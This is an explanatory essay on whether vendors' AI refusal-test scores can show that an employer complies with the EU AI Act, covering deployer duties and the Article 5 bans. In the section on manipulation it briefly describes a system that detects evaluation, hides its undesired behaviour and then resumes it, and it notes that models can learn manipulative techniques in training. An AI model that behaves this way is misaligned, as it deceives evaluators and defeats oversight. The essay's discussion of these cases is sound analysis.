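# Model Refusal Tests as Evidence That Deployers Comply with the Law

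## Refusal tests and deployer duties: the background

A refusal test gives an AI model requests it should decline and counts how often it declines them. Developers publish the results as evidence that a model is safe to release. An organisation that buys a product built on the model may want to treat the same results as evidence that its own use of the product is lawful. In the European Union, whether that use is lawful is a separate question from whether the model is safe to release, because the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) places duties on the organisations that use AI as well as on the companies that make it.

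Suppose an employer that runs a call centre is about to buy an AI assistant to summarise calls and coach staff. The AI Act bans the use of AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical and safety reasons. The vendor's test report shows that the model inside the assistant refused 98% of requests to infer how a worker was feeling. Based on this report, the employer would like to record that it complies with the ban.

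The 98% describes a model's answers to a set of test requests. To conclude from it that the employer's own conduct is compliant, the employer has to make several inferences and needs grounds for each one.

### What a refusal is and where it comes from

In the simplest case, a model refuses by replying that it is sorry but can't help. Developers train models to do this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Each sensitive category of request, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, has a written policy that separates safe outputs from unsafe ones. In the first round of training, the developers show a model each prompt together with the policy, record its reasoning and answers, and discard the unsafe answers. They then train the model to produce the remaining answers from the prompt alone,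 so that it no longer needs the policy text. The second round uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers, a separate model grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. Under the older approach, the grade depended on whether the model refused when it should have.

So a model learns to refuse requests based on a company's policy, and much of the testing is based on company policy too. The standard safety evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models cover requests in areas of the company's Usage Policy, along with user wellbeing and bias. A usage policy can overlap a good deal with a statute and still differ from it on what is allowed.

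The wording of a request can also affect whether a model refuses it. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two prompts asking for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. The model fully answered the prompt written in dry technical language and refused the one that stated the aim more openly.

With GPT-5, OpenAI moved away from all-or-nothing refusal. Training now scores each answer for safety, $s$, and helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product $r = h \cdot s$. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The most helpful answer that the policy allows gets the highest reward. This is often general information without the operational detail, or a refusal with alternatives. Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic.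 In their controlled comparison, answers became safer where the user's intent was ambiguous and stayed about as safe where it was plainly malicious.

This is probably good for users, but it makes refusals harder to count. If a user asks whether an agent sounded angry on a call, a model might decline to name an emotion but offer to list each time the agent interrupted the customer. Someone has to decide whether that reply counts toward the 98%.

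### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained network alone, while an AI system is the working product, which combines the model with its instructions, data, tools, filters and interface. The distinction matters here because the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act apply to AI systems, although using the two terms loosely is harmless for most purposes.

A refusal test result for one product may not hold for another product built on the same model. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that share one underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. When they flag a request, for example about cybersecurity, an older model answers instead. One outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single-turn requests about planning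 cyberattacks and similar tasks. That result cannot be applied to Mythos 5, which is the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The November 2026 versions keep this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Besides the model, the call-centre assistant includes the vendor's system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before any user types), a store of recordings, a transcription tool, a dashboard for supervisors, and perhaps a component that analyses tone of voice. The employer will switch on all of these, but the vendor's report covers only the model.

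### Whom the AI Act binds

The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built its own assistant on a licensed model and put it into service under its own name would be both a provider and a deployer.

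The duties of each depend on the tier of the system or its use. The strictest tier consists of prohibited practices. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, and emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions. Eight have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on sexual imagery made without consent and child abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a practice is banned only if it meets all of the several conditions in that ban, which must be assessed case by case. The ban on emotion recognition covers the use of a system as well as its sale, so an employer can break it with a product sold for another purpose.

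High-risk uses are lawful, but the system must meet certain requirements, and those who supply and use it have duties. These uses include tools for recruiting and managing workers, such as CV-sorting software, and emotion recognition where it isn't banned. Most of these duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, reports that the delay is 16 months for stand-alone uses such as employment and that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The call centre therefore gets no extra time to comply with the emotion recognition ban.

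Transparency duties require providers and deployers of certain AI systems to tell people what they are dealing with. An employer that lawfully used emotion recognition for safety reasons would still have to inform the workers exposed to it.

Separate rules bind the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The 98% in the vendor's report very likely refers to such a model. The model's maker may well be a third company, with different duties from the vendor and the employer.

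### From the refusal rate to the word "compliant"

Written out, the employer's reasoning is a chain of four statements:

1. The model refused these test items.
2. The model refuses requests of this kind.
3. The deployed system does not do the prohibited thing.
4. The deployer meets its duty.

Even reporting a refusal score without interpreting it assumes that whoever graded the answers correctly distinguished refusals from partial answers and polite compliance, and that the model tested is the one named in the report.

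To generalize from the test items to "requests of this kind", the employer has to assume that the items match what its supervisors would actually type in phrasing, language and format. It also has to assume that the law bans the kind of request being tested. The Bundesnetzagentur reads the emotion ban as limited to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. On that reading, the ban would not cover typed questions about the mood of an email.

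The argument depends most on the step from the model to the deployed system. This step assumes that the vendor ships the version of the model that it tested, and that the product's instructions, data and tools do not change the model's behaviour. It also assumes that the prohibited practice could happen only through a request that the model could refuse. The German regulator's example of a banned practice is a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, such as anger. If a speech component tags a call "agent: angry" before the transcript reaches the language model, nobody makes the request that the vendor tested.

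To conclude that it meets its duty, the employer must assume that the duty requires nothing beyond this one system behaving as it should. For example, it must assume that no other software in the building infers emotions and that no manager exports the recordings to a tool that does. If "compliant" is meant more broadly, it also covers other obligations. Article 4, for instance, requires deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, and refusal rates provide no evidence about those measures.

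Refusal isn't necessary for compliance either. The regulator does not count detecting fatigue as emotion recognition, and the ban has an exception for medical and safety uses. A model that helped with either kind of request would score worse on a crude refusal test, even though its deployer broke no rule.

### Validity as the standard

Researchers in educational and psychological testing have argued for about a century over validity, or when a score supports a conclusion. Shepard (2016) quotes the definition adopted by the main American professional bodies, which describes validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for proposed uses. Shepard points out that this definition combines interpretation and use in one idea. A refusal test can therefore be valid only for a particular interpretation and use. The same score of 98% can be good evidence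 that a model declines typed questions about workers' feelings but poor evidence that a call centre obeys the law.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies this to claims that reason from a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to a real use. Reynolds asks whether the steps in such a chain of reasoning connect at all, a question that comes before the usual one of how strong the weakest step is. Two studies can both be sound even if the conclusion of one does not supply the premise of the next. To check, Reynolds compares five things between each step and the next: the object under evaluation, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. All five differ in the call-centre example. The vendor recorded refusals by one model build on one date, whereas the employer's claim concerns the inferences a whole product makes about staff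 for as long as the product runs.

A hypothetical case from the same paper shows how two accurate figures can wrongly suggest that legal memos are reliable. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. Separately, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research application. If the application omits a controlling precedent on 20% of requests, and the lawyers' checking procedure doesn't include a search for missing cases, one memo in five is seriously defective even though both figures are true. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination based on how they were built, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for two of the leading products.

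Little of this checking has been done in AI evaluation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, summarises a review of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), few benchmarks, if any, have gone through validation of the concept behind them. Consistent results cannot replace that validation. A model could refuse 98% of the same items every week for a year, but if none of the items involved a voice recording, the employer would have learned nothing about how the model handles voice recordings.

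An employer can sometimes bypass the chain instead of repairing it, which Reynolds calls replacement. It examines its own system on its own cases and draws a narrower conclusion. The call centre could check what the assistant actually records about its agents with every component switched on, and use the vendor's figure only as a reason to shortlist the product. Neither company can do all of this alone. Only the vendor and the model's maker know which version they tested, on which items and with what settings, and the employer depends on them for notice when any of it changes. They in turn cannot observe what the employer's supervisors ask for and what they do with the answers, which only the employer can do.

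## Establishing who owes which duty

The AI Act attaches duties to what an organisation does with a particular AI system, so one company can be the deployer of one product and the provider of another. A contract that calls the employer a "customer" doesn't settle its role. To find out whose compliance a refusal rate could bear on, and for which duty, someone has to go through the chain of companies behind each system:

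1. Name the company that made the model, the company that supplies the system under its own name, and the organisation that uses the system.
2. Write down which regulated acts each of them performs: placing on the market, putting into service, or using.
3. Find the tier of the use: prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, or none of these.
4. Check whether anyone has rebranded, modified or repurposed the system, because this can move the provider's duties to them.
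5. Check which duties apply on the date of the claim.

The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. If the call centre is in Tunis and managers in Lyon read the assistant's coaching reports, the operator in Tunis has duties too. The law firm Stephenson Harwood advises companies in this position to bar their customers by contract from using the output in the EU.

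### Supplying and using a banned system

Article 5 prohibits three acts, which Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act allows a reader to match to companies:

- *Placing on the market* means making a system available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays for it.
- *Putting into service* means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the supplier's own use.
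- *Use* has no definition of its own, but it is the act that makes an organisation a deployer.

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the European Commission's reading of the article. The Guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Guidelines count any means of supply as "placing on the market", including cloud services or an API (an interface through which other software calls the system). A vendor can therefore place its software on the market without ever shipping a copy.

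In the call-centre example, the vendor places the assistant on the market and puts it into service, and the employer uses it. An employer whose own IT department built the assistant would both put it into service and use it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that in-house development falls outside the Act, yet the Guidelines include it under putting into service. The IT department can probably experiment freely until staff start to use what it built, which would reconcile the two positions.

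The ban on real-time biometric identification for law enforcement covers only use. The other bans cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, though the wording varies. For emotion recognition at work, the Act prohibits both putting a system into service "for this specific purpose" and using one to infer emotions. Suppose the vendor adds a feature that labels agents' moods from their voices, with no medical or safety reason. The vendor breaks the ban by supplying the feature to workplaces, and the employer breaks it by switching the feature on. Now suppose the vendor supplies only transcripts and summaries, and a supervisor uploads recordings and tells the assistant to mark the agents who sound angry. The employer has used an AI system to infer emotions, but the vendor probably hasn't put one into service for that purpose.

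The ban on harmful manipulation covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour, so a supplier's intentions don't always decide whether it applies. In *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the law firm Paul, Weiss warns that some bans can apply whatever the provider or deployer intended or knew.

The eight original bans may not be limited to providers and deployers, since the original text of Article 5 uses neither word. The July 2026 amendment does mention the deployer, but only where it limits the new ban on sexual imagery. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* argues that the original bans reach any entity that places a prohibited system on the market. On that view, a reseller that neither developed nor ran the software could also be in breach. The Guidelines concentrate on providers and deployers and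 don't resolve the question.

The bans in Article 5 apply to AI systems, so as worded they don't cover a company that supplies only a model. But a hosted chat product with standing instructions, filters and an interface is a system, and the maker that offers it in the EU under its own name is its provider.

### What the model's maker owes

Article 53 applies to makers of general-purpose AI models. The maker must keep technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties. It must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers that release a model openly under a free licence, including its weights (the learned parameters), are exempt from the documentation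 and information duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

Under Article 53, the model's maker owes the information duty to providers of AI systems who intend to build the model into a product, not to deployers. If the call-centre employer wants to know which items the 98% came from, it has no right under that article to an answer from the model's maker and has to get it from the vendor.

Makers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The maker must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack.

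Refusal tests fit most naturally under Article 55, which covers systemic risks. These are risks specific to the most capable models, with a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. But a maker could test thoroughly for such risks without checking whether a supervisor can get the model to guess an agent's mood. Neither article mentions refusal, although a maker may well use refusal training to mitigate a systemic risk.

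### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act lists tools for managing workers as high-risk, but makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. A product that just summarised calls might qualify, but one that profiled each agent could not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider makes this judgement, and if it decides that its product isn't high-risk, it must document its reasons before selling it.

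Article 16 lists the duties of a provider of a high-risk AI system. The provider must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data and technical documentation, and must take it through the conformity assessment (Article 43) before supplying it. The provider must also register the system, affix the CE marking (the label that declares conformity), correct faults and run a quality management system. If an authority asks, the provider must show that the AI system conforms.

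Article 26 contains the deployer's duties. For a high-risk version of the call-centre assistant, the employer would have to do the following:

- Take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff follow the provider's instructions for use.
- Assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supervisor who isn't allowed to overrule the assistant's ratings would not do.
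- Make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.
- Monitor the system in operation. If following the instructions may itself create a risk, the employer must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and stop using the system. It must report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first.
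- Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
- Inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

The employer would also have to tell agents if the system made, or helped to make, decisions about them.

A refusal can contribute directly to only one of these duties. If the instructions rule out a certain use, a model that refuses requests for that use may count as one of the employer's technical measures. The employer's own staff have to carry out the other duties, and the vendor's 98% doesn't show whether anyone kept the logs or talked to the works council.

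Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. This duty applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most high-risk uses outside critical infrastructure. It also applies to deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Two deployers can therefore have different duties even if they use the same product with the same test scores. For example, a municipal helpline that used an assistant in a high-risk way would have to do the assessment, while an ordinary private call centre that used it in the same way would not.

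The assessment describes the process in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, who is likely to be affected and what specific harms they face. It also covers human oversight and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also lets the deployer reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law may already require.

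### Notice and AI literacy

Article 50(3) requires the deployer to tell people about emotion recognition and to process their data in line with data protection law. The notice must be clear and reach people by their first exposure. There is an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. Notice doesn't make a banned use lawful. If the call centre reads agents' moods to coach them, the employer breaches Article 5 even if it tells them.

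Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of AI systems in every tier. The original text required them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support that literacy, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer that has done nothing for its staff still fails this duty. The legislators justified the change by citing the burden on companies, especially smaller ones.

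### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties in three situations. The first is when it puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The second is when it substantially modifies such a system and the system remains high-risk. The third is when it changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk. Ordinary employers are most likely to overlook the third.

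Suppose a logistics firm subscribes to a general chatbot that its provider sells for drafting and summarising text. The firm's HR department writes standing instructions, connects the chatbot to personnel files and has it screen warehouse staff for promotion. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the one the provider gives in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and none of these mention promotions. The firm has therefore given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose.

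The firm now counts as the provider of a high-risk system and owes all the duties in Article 16. Because it also uses the system, it owes the deployer's duties in Article 26. It would have to show that a promotion-screening tool meets the requirements, and a refusal rate that the vendor measured for a writing assistant would do little to show this.

The vendor stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the firm. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment to the article, this can include handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The vendor does not have to cooperate if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. The firm then has to meet the provider's duties without the vendor's documents. A firm buying a general chatbot should therefore check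 for such a statement before HR starts writing prompts.

This exception is awkwardly drafted. It says that "this paragraph" does not apply, but the same paragraph also releases the vendor from its role as provider. The rest of the sentence refers only to cooperation and documents, so the legislators probably meant to remove only those duties. Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the supplier of a model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. It isn't obvious how this applies to a vendor that has ruled out high-risk use.

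It is also unclear how much a deployer has to do before it has "modified" the purpose. Connecting a chatbot to personnel files and using it every quarter looks like a modification, but a manager who pastes in two appraisals once may only have misused the product. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, which may settle such cases.

### Which duties apply now

The legislators postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They left the general date for the transparency duties unchanged, as the law firm Steptoe points out. With the European Commission's date for the rules on general-purpose models, the timetable is as follows:

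- 2 February 2025: the original bans in Article 5, and Article 4 on literacy (with its softer wording since 27 July 2026).
- 2 August 2025: Articles 53 and 55, for makers of general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2026: Article 50, including notice of emotion recognition.
- 2 December 2026: the new ban on intimate imagery made without consent and child sexual abuse material. The Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the 2025 Guidelines don't cover it.
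- 2 December 2027: Articles 16, 25, 26 and 27 for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as employment.
- 2 August 2028: the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

An employer that records in December 2026 that it "complies with the AI Act" can therefore mean the bans, the notice and the literacy measures. It can't yet breach Article 26, and the logistics firm isn't yet the provider of a high-risk system.

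A high-risk system that a provider lawfully supplied before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. It doesn't affect the bans, and providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The exemption may not last long for products built on language models, since vendors often replace the underlying model and a replacement could well be a significant change.

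### Is only the deployer liable?

A common claim is that only the deploying organisation, never the model's maker, is liable for unlawful use. This is fairly accurate when a maker supplies a bare model, an unrelated vendor builds an ordinary summarising tool on it, and an employer uses the tool to infer its workers' emotions. The employer's use is then the obvious breach. Freshfields also describes deployers as accountable for how they use AI systems, but adds that most of the Act's obligations for AI systems fall on providers.

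The claim leaves out the vendor, which may have broken Article 5 by supplying the product, and the duties that makers themselves have under Articles 53 and 55. A maker that sells its own product must meet the obligations for both models and systems, according to PPC Land's trade press report *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The new ban on intimate imagery explicitly applies to suppliers, and a provider can break it by failing to build in adequate safeguards, even if it never intended the system to produce such images. A maker whose model goes into someone else's high-risk system can be fined for breaching Article 25(4) on written agreements.

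Model makers try to limit their exposure through their terms. On its help page *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, OpenAI lists the eight practices the Act originally banned, including workplace emotion inference and social scoring, and tells customers not to use its services for any of them. It mentions "certain technical safeguards" without describing them and says it expects customers to comply with the law.

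Such an exclusion is evidence that the supplier didn't intend the banned use, which matters where a ban depends on purpose. But sales materials are also evidence of intended purpose, so a vendor that prohibited emotion inference in its terms while advertising "frustration alerts" for supervisors would undermine its own argument. The exclusion is also weaker where an effect is enough for a breach. OpenAI's summary of the manipulation ban covers only techniques "intended" to distort behaviour, so a customer that followed the summary exactly could still break the law through an unintended effect. The exclusion also wouldn't free a supplier from cooperating under Article 25, because that exemption requires a statement about high-risk uses, most of which are lawful.

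"Liable" can also mean having to pay damages, which is a separate question from who owes a duty under the Act. Freshfields notes that no statute sets AI-specific rules on contractual liability, so companies have to write their own into their contracts. A contract can make the vendor reimburse the employer for a loss, but it generally doesn't change whom the Act binds. Article 25 allows an exception when a company puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, in which case a contract can allocate the duties differently.

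The table lists the main duties and whether a model's behaviour could discharge each one. "In part" means that good behaviour by the model would help the organisation meet the duty but leave it with more to do.

| Duty | Who owes it | Could model behaviour discharge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not supplying a system for a banned practice (Article 5) | Provider, and possibly any other supplier | In part. Refusals may prevent some banned outputs, but other components and the intended purpose count too. |
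| Not using a system for a banned practice (Article 5) | Deployer | In part. A refusal can block an attempt, but staff may have other tools or other routes. |
| Documentation, information for system providers, copyright policy, training summary (Article 53) | Maker of a general-purpose model | No. Refusal results belong in the documentation but don't replace it. |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity (Article 55) | Maker of a model with systemic risk | In part. Refusals can mitigate some risks. |
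| Meeting the high-risk requirements, quality management, conformity assessment, registration (Article 16) | Provider of a high-risk system, including a deployer that has become one | In part. Some requirements depend on how the system performs; the procedures do not. |
| Cooperation with a new provider, written agreements (Article 25) | Original provider; high-risk provider and its suppliers | No. |
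| Following the instructions for use (Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | In part. Refusals can be one of the technical measures. |
| Human oversight, input data, monitoring, logs, informing workers (Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | No. |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, providers of public services, certain credit and insurance deployers | No. |
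| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50(1)) | Provider | Largely, if the system reliably tells them. This is disclosure, and a refusal test doesn't measure it. |
| Notice of emotion recognition (Article 50(3)) | Deployer | Not by refusing. The system could display a notice, but the deployer must make sure that it reaches everyone exposed. |
| AI literacy measures (Article 4) | Provider and deployer | No. |

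## Listing the facts each prohibition requires

A practice breaches a ban in Article 5 only if it meets every condition of that ban, so an organisation is outside the ban if any one condition fails. For example, a call centre whose systems don't infer anyone's emotions needn't argue about whether coaching counts as a safety purpose. A vendor that offers a refusal rate as evidence is trying to show that one condition fails because its system doesn't do the banned thing. How far this helps depends on what can be learned from a model's answers.

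A refusal test produces transcripts of what someone typed to the model and what the model produced. A reader can sometimes tell from a transcript alone whether a prohibition's condition is met. For other conditions, the transcript is a clue that needs support from another record, and some conditions depend on facts outside the conversation.

Article 5 sets the conditions, and the European Commission's non-binding Guidelines provide most of the detail on what they mean. A judge could read a condition more widely or more narrowly than the Guidelines do, and the Commission calls its examples only indicative. The Commission also wants the bans read narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines, which are up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

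The bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring and emotion recognition all require the supply or use of an AI system. A model transcript from the employer's live product is some evidence of use, but one from the vendor's test shows only that the vendor used the model.

### Harmful manipulation

Point (a) of Article 5(1) adds three more conditions:

- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
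- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also run from the technique through the behaviour to the harm.

The Act doesn't define the techniques. The European Commission describes subliminal techniques as ones that work outside a person's awareness, such as images flashed too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, such as through messages tailored to an individual's weaknesses. People may notice the attempt and still be unable to resist it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

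A language model can manipulate or deceive in text, so a model transcript may contain the banned technique even if nobody planned it. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they won approval from the people who rated its answers during training.

Other techniques leave little or no trace in the text. An image flashed on the screen is part of the interface rather than the text. A false statement looks like a true one until someone checks it, and a message that exploits a person's debts can look ordinary to a reader who doesn't know what data the system held.

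One of the Guidelines' examples of deception is a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission thinks that Article 5 may prohibit this if significant harm is reasonably likely. The test transcripts of such a system would show no undesired behaviour, so an investigator would have to compare them with transcripts from ordinary use.

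The Commission would probably not count it as a deceptive technique when a system merely hallucinates, meaning that it produces false information nobody intended, especially if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and nobody uses the system in a sensitive field such as health or elections. It treats incidental manipulation similarly if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The same false sentence could therefore be a deceptive technique in one product and a tolerated fault in another, and a reader would need the provider's records to tell which.

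#### Distortion and harm

A manipulative objective is different from the system's intended purpose and will rarely appear in the provider's instructions or sales materials. The provider, the deployer or the system itself can have such an objective. If none of them does, a manipulative effect is enough. The Commission doesn't require the effect to have happened, but it does require sufficient indication that the effect is likely, based on the circumstances, the science and the system's known real-world impact.

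To distort behaviour materially, a technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission takes this standard from EU consumer law, which considers the effect on an average person in the targeted group. Consumer law doesn't require proof that a certain percentage of people would have fallen for a practice, so a benchmark score can't by itself establish whether a technique meets the standard. Where a system tailors its messages to individuals, an authority may look at its effect on a particular person instead. A model transcript shows what that person read and perhaps how they replied, but not what they would have decided without the system.

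The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, scale and duration, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the people affected are. Bruises and passing discomfort are generally not significant. The Commission also considers whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what they did to prevent it. They aren't responsible for harm caused by outside events they could neither foresee nor control.

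In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot meant to help people stay healthy pushes users into excessive exercise without rest or water. If some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, the ban applies even though the provider did not intend the harm. A model transcript would be strong evidence here, because a reader could see the advice and recognise the danger. An investigator would still need to find out who used the chatbot and what precautions the provider had taken.

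#### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not cover ordinary persuasion, which the Commission describes as being open about its aims, giving relevant and accurate information, and leaving people able to choose freely. Consent can also matter. For example, a language-learning product may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and agree. Advertising isn't manipulative in itself, and a practice is more likely to be lawful if it complies with data protection and consumer law.

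Two of the Commission's examples concern customers' emotions. In one, a system analyses them with the customers' knowledge to give better support, which counts as persuasion. In the other, a system secretly infers them to offer more expensive products when people are most likely to buy, which counts as manipulation. In a call centre, both systems might show the agent the same prompt, "Mention the premium plan now." To tell them apart, an investigator would have to know what the company told the customer and why the prompt appeared at that moment.

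Even a clearly deceptive text can be lawful if it isn't likely to cause significant harm. The Commission gives the example of fake phishing messages that teach staff about cybersecurity. A model that refuses to write such a message hasn't prevented a banned practice.

### Exploitation of vulnerabilities

Under point (b), the system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but it need not use a special technique. Material distortion of behaviour, significant harm and a causal link are still required. Nobody has to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission assumes that people with these vulnerabilities already have less protection against such influence.

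The Bundesnetzagentur's overview repeats the conditions of point (a) under point (b), apparently by mistake. A compliance officer who copied that list would look for subliminal or deceptive techniques, which point (b) doesn't require, and might clear a product the Act bans.

The list of vulnerable groups is closed. Loneliness is not on it, since anyone can be lonely, although exploiting a lonely person may fall under point (a). Temporary unemployment, heavy debt and migration status may count as specific social or economic situations. According to the Commission, a system that disadvantages poor people because of skewed training data doesn't automatically exploit them, but it does if the provider or deployer knows of the unlawful discrimination and the likely significant harm and does nothing.

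Sometimes the exploitation is in the output. The Commission gives the hypothetical example of an AI-powered toy that offers children virtual praise for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. A transcript of the toy's side of the conversation would show most of what an investigator needs. A call-centre transcript could also show exploitation if a customer mentioned that she was 84 and confused by the figures, and the assistant pressed her to sign that day.

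In other cases the vulnerability comes from the choice of audience. The Guidelines give the example of an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. The advertisements might be so bland that any model would write them. The evidence would be in the targeting criteria, which the model that wrote the advertisements may never have received.

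### Social scoring

Point (c) concerns systems that evaluate or classify people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or their personal or personality characteristics. The score must lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour, or both.

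The European Commission interprets the first half of this broadly. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include performance at work. The phrase "over a certain period" means the ban does not cover a single rating from one specific context, but the Commission warns against using this limit to get round the ban.

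The second half does more to distinguish banned scoring from lawful scoring. Treatment is unfavourable if the person fares worse than others, even without particular damage. It is detrimental if the person suffers some harm. Favouring one group can count as unfavourable treatment because everyone else fares worse.

Two insurance examples from the Guidelines show the difference between unlawful and lawful practices. In the first, which the Commission considers unacceptable, a life insurer obtains customers' spending data from a bank, and an AI system uses these unrelated data to recommend higher premiums or refusal of cover. In the second, a motor insurer that offers tariffs based on driving data raises the premium of a customer whose device shows speeding. This is lawful if the increase is proportionate to the risk. Either system might produce only a name, a risk score and a recommended premium,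 so its output would not show whether the practice was lawful.

The score needn't be the only cause of the treatment, but it must play a sufficiently important part. The organisation that acts on the score can be different from the company that calculates it. In support, the Commission cites a 2023 judgment of the EU Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring business, although that case concerned data protection law. When one company scores people and another turns them down, the scoring company's model transcripts end before the treatment begins.

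Suppose the call-centre assistant rates each agent's calls over three months, and the employer uses the ratings to plan training. This would probably be lawful under point (c), since the Commission mentions specific employee evaluations among the practices that are not prohibited as such. The ban might apply if the employer added data from agents' private social media accounts, or used the ratings to decide who could rent a company flat. The assistant's output might be the same in every case, such as "Agent 14: 2 out of 5".

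Under the Guidelines, if an authority checks a scoring system, the provider and the deployer must each demonstrate, within their responsibilities, that the practice is legitimate and justified. The Commission expects them to explain how the system works and to identify the types and sources of data. They should also show that they collected the data lawfully, that the data come only from the relevant social context, that the system performs as intended, and that any bad consequences for people are justified and proportionate. A refusal rate might help show whether the system performs as intended, but it can't replace the other evidence.

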